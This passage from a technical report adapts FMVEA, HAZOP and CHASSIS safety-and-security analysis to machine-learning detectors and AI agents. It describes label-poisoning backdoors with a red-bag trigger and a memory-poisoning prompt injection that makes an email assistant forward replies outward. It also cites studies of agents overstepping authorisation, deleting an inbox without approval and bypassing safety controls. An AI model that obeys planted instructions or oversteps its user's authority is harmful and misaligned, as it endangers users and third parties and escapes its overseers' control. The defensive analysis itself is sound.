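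STRIDE-AI finds accidental failures as well as attacks, but its last step maps all of them to threats. For example, it maps defective requirements to denial of service, although Mauri and Damiani know of no direct attack on requirements. An FMVEA team could reuse the lists of assets and failure modes, but would have to put accidental failures in separate rows and work out the effects, because the lists don't include them.

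Later work still focuses on assets. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) argues that defenders must first understand which components an attacker wants to influence, and that attackers can reach them through ordinary software vulnerabilities. For the pedestrian detector, a weak password on the picture store could let an attacker poison a label.

### Microsoft's lists of failure modes

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint project of Microsoft and Harvard, had already listed 11 attacks alongside 6 unintended failures. According to the list, seven of the attacks do not break any access rule in the traditional sense. These include data poisoning and physical objects that fool a model, because the attacker uses the same channels as everyone else.

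FMVEA's vulnerability column must therefore cover more than missing passwords and open ports. Schmittner and colleagues had pointed to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses, as one source of entries. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) suggests treating the 11 attacks as candidates for that catalogue. The attacks would first need some rewording as weaknesses, because "poisoning" describes what the attacker does rather than the weakness that allows it, which is that the manufacturer trains on pictures nobody has checked.

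The intentional and unintended failures in the 2019 list do not match up well. Common corruptions, such as fog or image noise, are a natural counterpart to physical objects that fool a model. But the list includes poisoned data without labelling mistakes, and compromised files without damaged ones. Siva Kumar and colleagues define an unintended failure as an outcome that is formally correct but unsafe, which excludes plain mistakes. An FMVEA team would have to add these mistakes.

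Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) reports that in 2020 the company worked with the research organisation MITRE and 11 others on a matrix of attacks, which became MITRE ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI. It also reports that in 2025 Microsoft's red team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, carried out an FMEA of AI agents, systems that use a model to plan and take actions such as sending email. This analysis again included accidents, which the matrix had left out.

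*Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists 16 security failures and 11 safety failures. "Safety" is broader here than in car engineering and includes bias and users' emotional attachment to an agent. Both kinds of failure share one list of eight effects. For instance, "incorrect decision-making" can result from a hijacked agent or from one that favours some employees when it schedules meetings. This resembles FMVEA's idea of two chains leading to the same effect, but the taxonomy has no ratings and does not pair failures with attacks.

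Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories. Six are attacks, such as hiding instructions in an image for an agent that operates a computer screen. The seventh is an agent revealing how it works, which matters mainly because it helps attackers. The additions come from a year of red teaming, so they provide little evidence about whether agents also fail accidentally in new ways.

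### FMEA variants for machine learning

The other line of work comes from safety and quality engineering. (*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, a 2025 review, concerns something else, the use of AI to improve FMEA itself.)

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to each step of a medical workflow. It attributes faulty predictions to hardware failure, an unstable model or improper input, but does not list attacks as a cause. Its occurrence scale is useful for FMVEA's failure rows because it uses error rates, from below 0.01 percent ("failure unlikely") to above 5 percent ("failures inevitable"). A car team would have to decide what to count as a failure. A detector that misses 7 percent of nearby pedestrians, as SMIRK's requirements allow, would fall into the worst class if the team counted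 misses in every picture. Counting people missed in several pictures in a row would better reflect the danger.

In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) treat machine learning as a production process. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, which develops autonomous vehicles. Their process has eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback from the deployed model. The template lists causes and best practices for each step and keeps the traditional risk priority number. Guidewords also help analysts identify failures in these steps. In preprocessing, "missing" leads them to consider poor handling of missing values, and "incorrect" to consider wrong scaling.

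Their description of the process covers 37 potential failures. Only one is about security, a breach while the team imports data, and it mainly concerns exposing sensitive data. The eleven steps also omit labelling, where both honest mistakes and poisoned labels enter. *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) fills that gap with a step for constructing ground truth, the answers that the model should learn. It also adds a hazard analysis at the start and rating criteria written for machine learning. It relates the method only to safety standards.

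Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, put failures and attacks in one table of 12 failure modes, with causes, warning signs and controls. One row covers both "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false information in an agent's memory, and "zombie memory", in which the agent keeps using outdated information. The causes listed in that row are weaknesses of the memory store, such as a lack of rules for resolving contradictions, and don't include an attacker. The controls also address different problems. Letting old entries expire helps against outdated information but would not stop newly planted false information. With separate rows, a team could see which problem each control addresses.

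| Work | Accidental failures | Attacks | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Yes, but no plain mistakes | Yes | None |
| Mauri and Damiani | Yes, but mapped to threats | Yes | DREAD, for threats |
| *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* | Yes | None among the causes of faulty predictions | Risk priority number |
| Schmitt and colleagues (2025) | Yes | One entry | Risk priority number |
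| Bryan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None |
| Pan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | None |

None of the works in the table gives failures and attacks separate, paired rows with ratings for both, as FMVEA would.

### Six rows for the pedestrian detector

The following table shows what such rows could look like for the car whose detector the manufacturer retrains every three months. The example does not come from a source.

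| Row | Asset | Kind | Cause | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Camera picture | Failure | Low sun behind a pedestrian leaves only a dark outline | The detector misses the pedestrian |
| 1b | Camera picture | Attack | A pedestrian carries a bag with a printed pattern that someone designed to fool the detector | The detector misses the pedestrian |
| 2a | Training labels | Failure | Annotators overlook people half hidden by parked cars | The next version misses such people |
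| 2b | Training labels | Attack | An employee of the labelling company marks people with red bags as "no pedestrian" | The next version misses people with red bags |
| 3a | Model file | Failure | A storage fault changes part of the file during an update | The detector gives wrong answers |
| 3b | Model file | Attack | Someone with access to a parked car installs a different detector | The detector gives the answers the attacker wants |

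The six rows have very different causes, but in each one the car may fail to brake for a pedestrian, so they all get the same severity. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* offers an explanation. Faults specific to machine learning, such as a flawed training set, can only raise the error rate, and the resulting failure is always an incorrect output for some input, as with most other software.

The paper concludes that the usual failure analysis still applies. That is reasonable for the accidents, but an error rate is a poor guide to the attacks. If red bags are rare in the test pictures, the poisoned labels in row 2b will hardly change the measured error rate.

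### When one measure covers both rows

A team can use the pairs to look for measures that help against both the failure and the attack.

| Pair | Helps mainly against the failure | Helps mainly against the attack | Can help against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera picture | More training pictures with low sun | Training on pictures with adversarial patterns | Letting the radar trigger braking on its own |
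| Training labels | Clearer instructions for annotators | Restricting who can change labels | A second, independent labelling |
| Model file | A checksum stored with the file | Locking access to the controller | A digital signature from the manufacturer |

The model file is the clearest case. A checksum is a short number calculated from the file's contents. It reveals accidental damage, but an attacker who replaces the file can also replace the checksum. A signature that only the manufacturer can produce reveals both damage and replacement, as long as the car checks it and the attacker cannot disable the check.

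Siva Kumar and colleagues mention a public collection of ready-made models in which one file did not match its published fingerprint and 22 had no fingerprint. They take the mismatch as a sign of tampering, though a damaged file would also fail to match. The user does not need to know which happened, because the right response to either is not to load the file.

A second labelling is less reliable at catching attacks than honest mistakes. Suppose a collection has 100,000 labels, of which 2,000 are honest mistakes and 100 were poisoned by one annotator. A random sample of 1,000 pictures, relabelled by someone else, would contain about 20 honest mistakes and one poisoned label, with a 37 percent chance of containing no poisoned label at all. That sample is large enough to estimate the quality of the labels, but a single poisoned label would look like one more mistake. The team would do better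 to check some of each annotator's work, because the poisoned labels all come from one person.

The step at which a measure is applied also matters. In the solar power case, the signature was applied before the labels were added, so it could not protect them. Similarly, the manufacturer's signature on the model file does not protect against rows 2a and 2b, because the detector would already have learned from bad labels when the manufacturer signed it.

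For the first pair, as for poisoned data, *AI Security Map* (2025) also lists certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that changes below a certain size cannot alter the model's answer. The guarantee holds whether or not a change is deliberate, but low sun can change the whole picture by more than the limit. The radar helps because neither sunlight nor ink affects it, but it also causes more ghost braking.

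### Scoring an attack that needs no network

FMVEA's attack score is the sum of four ratings, each from 1 to 3, with two for the attacker and two for the system. The attackers below have the same ratings as the hacker and the insider in the engine test stand example. The system ratings are illustrative.

| Attack | Attacker | Motivation | Capabilities | Reachability | Unusualness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
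| 1b: Printed pattern | Hacker | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2b: Poisoned labels | Insider | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3b: Replaced model file | Hacker | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

The printed pattern gets the lowest reachability rating because Schmittner and colleagues define reachability by network connection, and the pattern reaches the car through its camera rather than through the connection used for updates. As a result, the pattern scores the same as replacing the model file, which requires special electronics and access to a parked car.

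By this measure, the engine test stand's internal cable, which scored a 2, is easier to reach than a camera filming a public street. The definition made more sense for industrial equipment, whose sensors are usually behind a fence.

If reachability counted physical access, the pattern would get a 3, since anyone can walk in front of the car, and its total would rise from 7 to 9. A revised scale, proposed here, could cover every route by which an attacker can influence the component:

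- **1:** only from inside a restricted area
- **2:** through a private network or limited physical access, such as a parked car
- **3:** through a public network or from a public place

Teams would have to rate old tables again before comparing them with new ones. Almost any street-facing sensor would also score a 3, so the scale would not help rank attacks on those sensors.

The capabilities rating has a different flaw, which is that it doesn't account for how much skill and equipment the attack requires, only for what the attacker has. If the hacker publishes the pattern and an unskilled prankster prints it, the prankster's total with the revised reachability scale is 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8, while the hacker's stays at 9. No score has gone up, even though the attack has become much easier. In SAHARA, publishing the pattern raised the level of the same threat from 2 to 4.

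One solution would be to rate capabilities relative to the attack, from 1 (the attacker lacks most of what the attack requires) to 3 (the attacker has everything it requires). Before publication, the prankster would get a 1 and the hacker, who still has to design the pattern, would get a 2. After publication, both would get a 3, which would bring each total to 10.

### Backdoors need two causes

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave only when a specific trigger appears. Row 2b describes a backdoor but omits its trigger. The poisoned labels do no harm until a person with a red bag stands in front of a car.

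FMEA and FMVEA examine one cause at a time. If a team gave each cause its own row, both rows could look insignificant. The team might write "no effect in ordinary tests" for the poisoned labels and "no effect" for the red bag, because the bag is harmless in front of a clean detector.

In an example from Siva Kumar and colleagues, a model mistakes stop signs for speed limit signs only if somebody has put a special sticker on them. If the trigger is a red bag instead, an ordinary shopper can supply it without knowing. The sequence then starts with an attack but is completed by coincidence, so it belongs partly to FMVEA's attack chain and partly to its failure chain.

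Mauri and Damiani classify a threat as atomic if it needs one condition and composite if it needs several, and they draw the conditions as a tree. A tree for the red bag could look like this.

- The car does not brake for a person with a red bag. This requires both of the following:
  - The detector misses people with red bags, which requires all of these:
    - Someone poisons the labels.
    - The second labelling does not reveal it.
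    - The release tests include too few red bags.
  - A person with a red bag is in front of the car, for either of these reasons:
    - The attacker gives red bags away.
    - A passer-by happens to own one.

The manufacturer cannot control who carries a red bag, so it has to break the chain at one of the first three conditions.

Adding probabilities to the tree takes care. Suppose one release in 100 has the backdoor and one pedestrian in 1,000 carries a red bag. With the backdoored release, every car in the fleet misses one pedestrian in 1,000 until the next update, while the other 99 releases don't have this problem. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an average of one missed pedestrian in 100,000, which hides the difference between releases. If the attacker gives red bags away, an estimate based on how many ordinary shoppers carry them is also too low.

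Bryan and colleagues tested a similar two-step attack on an email assistant with a memory. They used prompt injection, which means placing text where a language model will read it and follow it as an instruction. One email contained an instruction to forward the assistant's future replies about the company's code to an outside address, and the assistant stored this in its memory. Later, harmless questions about the code triggered the forwarding in 4 of 10 cases. In the other 6, the assistant had not checked its memory before replying. When they instructed it to check its memory before every reply, the attack's success rate rose to over 80 percent.

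The instruction to check the memory was sensible, but it made the attack about twice as successful. A row for "poisoned memory" alone would give a team no reason to consider that instruction. Microsoft reports a similar combination in attacks on deployed agents, where its red team often used prompt injection and memory poisoning together.

In an FMVEA table, the extra column for what an attack makes possible next would link the row for the poisoned labels to the row for the red bag. The poisoned-labels row could then take its severity from the red-bag row, so that a team sorting by severity would not overlook it. The link should stay open until someone has removed the poisoned pictures from the training data, because retraining on them is likely to restore the backdoor.

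## Extending CHASSIS with misuse cases for learned systems and AI agents

CHASSIS starts from what people do with a system, so a team can apply it to a learned component without knowing how the component works internally. There appears to be no published CHASSIS analysis of such a component. The closest work either uses language models to draft misuse cases for ordinary software or adapts guidewords, the prompts that CHASSIS takes from HAZOP, to data and models.

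### Guidewords for data and models

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) extended HAZOP to systems with learned components. They tried their method, HILLS, on an underwater robot that uses a camera to find its dock.

A HILLS team works on three levels. The system level covers the robot's hardware, data transmission and users, much as in an ordinary HAZOP. The lifecycle level covers how people collect and label data, train the model and deploy it. The innermost level covers the layers of the neural network. The team can skip this level if it has already dealt with every hazard on the other two.

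At the system level, "no action" means that the robot stops steering and drifts in the current, for example because the camera sends no data. At the lifecycle level, "wrong label" leads to a detector that often makes mistakes. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard, because a mislabelled picture does no damage until the robot acts on what it learned.

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry, where the guideword "less" might mean too little water. Qi and colleagues gave three guidewords new meanings and added five more. The last column gives invented examples for an AI agent that reads customers' messages and changes their accounts.

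| Guideword | Meaning in HILLS | Example for a support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Incomplete structure, definition or setting | The training examples define "close an account" only for customers with one home |
| Less | A smaller amount of data | Few examples come from customers with two homes |
| More | A large amount of data | Thousands of similar billing questions crowd out rarer requests |
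| Wrong | Wrong setting or value | An annotator labels a request to move an account as a request to close it |
| Invalid | Invalid value or data flow, possibly in conflict with other components | Examples contain account numbers that the account system no longer uses |
| Incomplete | Incomplete value | Messages break off before the address |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has changed the data | Someone plants examples that teach the agent to obey a code word |
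| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | Messages are too vague for anyone to tell what the customer wanted |

"Perturbed" is the only guideword in the table that implies an attacker. The other seven describe deviations that could come from a mistake or an attack. A CHASSIS team that adopted this list could keep "perturbed" for the security session and use the others in both the safety and security sessions, asking, for instance, who might gain from a wrong label.

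HILLS also uses guidewords to connect the levels. If "no localisation" appears on one level and "no action" on another, the team checks whether one causes the other because both contain "no". Qi and colleagues concede that this works only if the experts choose the same words, and that the choice is subjective.

### A support agent that can cut off electricity

The following example does not come from a source. An electricity supplier uses an AI agent to answer support messages. The agent can look up, change and close accounts. When an account closes, the account system sends a command to the smart meter in that home to switch off the power.

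In steps 1 to 3 of CHASSIS, the team describes the intended use. The use cases are "handle a support message" and "close an account". The people involved are the customer, the supplier's support staff and the home's residents, who may not include the customer.

In step 4, the team applies guidewords to the use cases. The airport lights engineers found the guideword "other" ambiguous, but for "close an account" the ambiguity is useful because different readings lead to different misuse cases. The agent could close an account other than the one the customer meant, which is an accident, or close an account at the request of someone other than the customer, which is an attack.

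Step 5 adds the details as text. In the safety misuse case, a customer has a house and a flat, each with an account in the customer's name. The customer has just moved out of the flat and asks the supplier to close the account for "the old place". The agent closes the account for the house, which has the older contract. Someone in the house depends on an electric breathing machine.

In the security misuse case, an attacker uses prompt injection to harm a particular customer. The attacker sends the supplier a question about a bill and adds a paragraph that looks like a note from the supplier's staff. According to the note, the targeted customer has moved out and the agent should close their account today. This can work because a language model receives its developers' instructions and the incoming message as one run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

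A chatbot without tools might merely give a strange answer. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) points out that an agent's tools turn a deviation in the text into real actions. *ASTRIDE* (2025) says traditional threat modelling does not effectively capture threats such as prompt injection, and it extends STRIDE with threats specific to AI. A CHASSIS team does not need a new category for these threats, because the team describes each misuse in its own words.

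Step 6 turns both texts into sequence diagrams. The table describes these diagrams in words and marks in bold the point where things go wrong, which an analyst would draw in red.

| | Failure sequence | Misuse sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks the agent to close the account for "the old place" | The attacker sends a billing question with the false staff note |
| 2 | The agent looks up the customer's accounts and finds two | **The agent treats the note as an instruction** |
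| 3 | **The agent takes "the old place" to mean the house** | The agent looks up the victim's account |
| 4 | The agent tells the account system to close the account | The agent tells the account system to close the account |
| 5 | The account system tells the meter to switch off the power | The account system tells the meter to switch off the power |
| 6 | The agent writes to the customer: "Your account is closed" | The agent answers the attacker's billing question |
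| 7 | The breathing machine in the house stops | The victim's home goes dark |

The two entries in the HAZOP table of step 7 would have different causes but the same hazard, an occupied home without electricity. Step 8 produces the requirements, which follow Sindre and Opdahl's rule of leaving the means of prevention to the designers.

- **Safety requirement:** a misread message must not lead the supplier to switch off the power in an occupied home.
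- **Security requirement:** text in a message must not cause a change to an account over which the sender has no authority.

### Where a human check would stop both

An FMVEA table could list "misreads a request" and "follows a planted instruction" as two rows for the agent with the same effect, but it would not show who finds out or when. In the failure sequence, the customer gets a confirmation only after the agent has closed the account, and cannot tell from "your account is closed" which account it was. In the misuse sequence, the only reply goes to the attacker. The table might not mention the person with the breathing machine, because that person is not a component.

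The diagrams also help the team decide where to put a human check. An employee who read all incoming messages might notice the false staff note, but would see nothing wrong with the customer's honest request. A check on the replies would come too late. Both sequences pass through step 4, the agent's request to close an account, so a check between steps 4 and 5 could stop either one.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that an agent with excessive privileges spreads errors and malicious actions quickly. A technical limit at the same point could let the agent change only the sender's own accounts. This would stop the prompt injection but not the accident, because the flat and the house belong to the same customer. An attacker who could write in the victim's name would also get past the limit, but could close the account with an ordinary request instead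 of prompt injection.

How well the check works depends on what the employee sees. A prompt that says only "Close account 5521?" gives the employee no reason to refuse. The employee needs the original message, the address and the account holder's name, and may still misunderstand "the old place". Contacting the people at the address before switching off the power would be safer.

People also approve things they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked only 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions. The supplier's staff would know their business better than Yan's participants knew the simulation, but they might have to check hundreds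 of requests in a shift.

The agent should not decide when the check takes place. In *DelegationBench* (2026), models choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Presenting the same decision in equivalent ways changed how often a single model chose to act by up to 52.5 percentage points. The account system should therefore require confirmation for every closure. *DelegationBench* also contrasts permanently deleting a file with moving it to a trash folder, from which the user can restore it for 30 days. The supplier could similarly wait five days after writing to the address before it switches off the power.

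### An agent that oversteps its instructions

Suppose a customer writes that they cannot pay the winter bill and asks to pay in instalments. The agent arranges the instalments but also closes the account to stop the debt from growing. It understood the message, every tool worked and nobody attacked it. This case is hard to place in CHASSIS, where teams look for accidents in one session and attackers in another.

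In February 2026, an agent began deleting messages from its user's real inbox although she had told it to wait for her approval, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026).

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, turned 44 documented cases of overstepping into 286 test tasks and ran them with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort, in three software frameworks. In 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something its user had not authorised. The tasks deliberately contain temptations, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, for example from the user's own wording or old records (23.5 percent), than under a planted malicious instruction (17.6 percent). A supplier that tested its agent only with prompt injection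 could miss much of the overstepping.

One response is to add a third kind of actor to the diagrams, alongside people who make mistakes and people who attack. Røstad's *An extended misuse case notation* offers a precedent. It gives insiders their own symbol because they have easier access than outsiders and can exploit different weaknesses. An agent with permission to close accounts also has that kind of access.

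The existing definitions are already wide enough to cover an AI agent that oversteps. Røstad quotes Sindre and Opdahl's definition of a misuser as an actor who starts a misuse case "either intentionally or inadvertently". A misuser also does not have to be a person. In the safety session on air traffic radio, Raspotnig and colleagues drew the communication channel as a mis-actor, and the airport lights engineers drew many parts of their system the same way. An overstepping agent therefore counts as an insider who misuses the system without meaning harm.

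Participants in the safety session can also find the case by using the HAZOP guideword "as well as". Applied to "handle a support message", it gives the deviation that the agent does something in addition to what the customer asked. This leads to a requirement that the agent must not close an account unless the account holder asked for it. The check between steps 4 and 5 would apply here too.

In the safety session, analysts have no reason to ask what happens after the check blocks an action. Unlike a broken sensor, an agent may respond by trying another tool. If the account system rejects the closure, the agent could switch the customer to a prepayment tariff, which cuts off the power when the credit runs out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy based on users' reports, includes 88 reports of agents that bypassed or disabled safety or security controls to proceed with a task. It also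 includes 498 reports of agents that acted outside the scope of the task and 276 of agents that took consequential steps without asking.

Overstepping also needs different remedies from a misread request. Better reading comprehension should reduce misreadings, but across Zhang and colleagues' 24 configurations, those that completed more tasks did not overstep less. A human check may also be weaker against overstepping, because overstepping can look helpful. In Yan's study, 88 percent of the participants who had to approve each action let the agent telephone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call.

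A third actor is therefore unnecessary, but the agent needs a place in both sessions. In the safety session, the team can use the guide word "as well as" to look for cases where the agent oversteps its task. In the security session, it can treat the agent as an insider without malice who might find a way around each barrier. A separate symbol for the agent could serve as a reminder. Without the security session, a team would probably classify overstepping as a "misread request" and try to solve it with a better model.

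A misuse case has to end in a loss, but agents can also overstep without causing one. In Zhang and colleagues' results, 36.6 percent of the overstepping occurred in tasks where it did no direct harm to safety or privacy. To cover these tasks, a CHASSIS team would have to count the user's loss of control as a loss. That is reasonable for an agent that handles accounts. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how permissions that users grant for one purpose gradually extend to broader activities. For example, an agent that closes an empty flat's account without asking this month may close the account of an occupied one next month.

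### More use cases than a team can draw

The example has two use cases, but real agents have many more tools. Yan collected 538 tools from 36 tool servers (programs that make tools available to agents), or about 15 per server. In the industrial trials of CHASSIS, both companies spent about 100 minutes on one or two functions and skipped some steps. At 100 minutes per tool, analysing an agent with 15 tools would take 25 hours. Those tools form 210 ordered pairs, such as "arrange instalments" followed by "close an account", and examining every pair at the same rate would take 350 hours.

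The problem predates AI agents, as *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) warns that HAZOP suffers from a combinatorial explosion when analysts consider too many deviations. With agents, even a complete list of tools would not cover every way they could be used. *ARGOS* (2026), which concerns robots instructed in everyday language, criticises hazard analyses that start from a fixed list of functions, because users create new behaviour with each open-ended instruction.

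A quicker approach is to start from the actions that can do lasting harm and work backwards. Yan groups tools by consequence, with categories for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. The electricity supplier would add "switching off power". If three of its agent's 15 tools could do serious harm, the team could draw sequences for those three in about five hours. The team would still have to consider how harmless tools might lead to those three, and could miss an unusual route. A check directly before the harmful action also covers such routes, which is another reason to put it there.

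People should group the tools themselves if the list is short. Yan had a language model label tools from their descriptions, and its action-type labels exactly matched the human ones for only 69 percent of 100 tools it had not seen before. In a simulation with rules that forbade whole categories, the model's labeling errors let through 14 percent of the tools that the rules should have blocked.

Language models can also draft the misuse cases. In *Generating Abuse Stories and Misuse Cases using Large Language Models*, Cheh, Shing and colleagues (2024) gave five models descriptions of intended use and asked them for attacks. The models produced many diverse attacks, but the researchers needed extensive work to extract the meaningful results. The drafts covered only attacks, so a CHASSIS team would have to ask for accidents separately.

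Studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models on related documents.

| Study | What the model drafted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Leveraging Large Language Models for Use Case Model Generation from Software Requirements* (2025) | Use case models, with five professional engineers | 60 percent less modelling time, with quality on a par |
| *Can LLMs Generate User Stories* (2025) | Short descriptions of what users want | Coverage similar to people's, but less diversity and creativity |
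| Garcia and colleagues (2026) | User stories and use cases, with students | Mean time fell from 12 to 6 minutes, but the results were more generic and resembled one another |
| Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* | 84 security requirements, which the researchers merged into 27 | Testability of only 44.4 percent |

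The time savings matter most in the first three steps of CHASSIS, which the researchers prepared for the engineers in the industrial trials. A model could draft the use cases from existing documents for the engineers to correct, as the airport lights group corrected the researchers' drafts.

Misuse cases are a harder test because the valuable ones are unexpected. Generic drafts would probably include prompt injection but might omit the customer with two homes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) used a model to generate scenarios for an STPA analysis of AI deployment, and cautions that such help can skew which scenarios analysts consider and does not guarantee full coverage. A team could reduce the skew by holding its own session before comparing its list with the model's. This order would also preserve the discussion that the engineers in the industrial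 trials valued.
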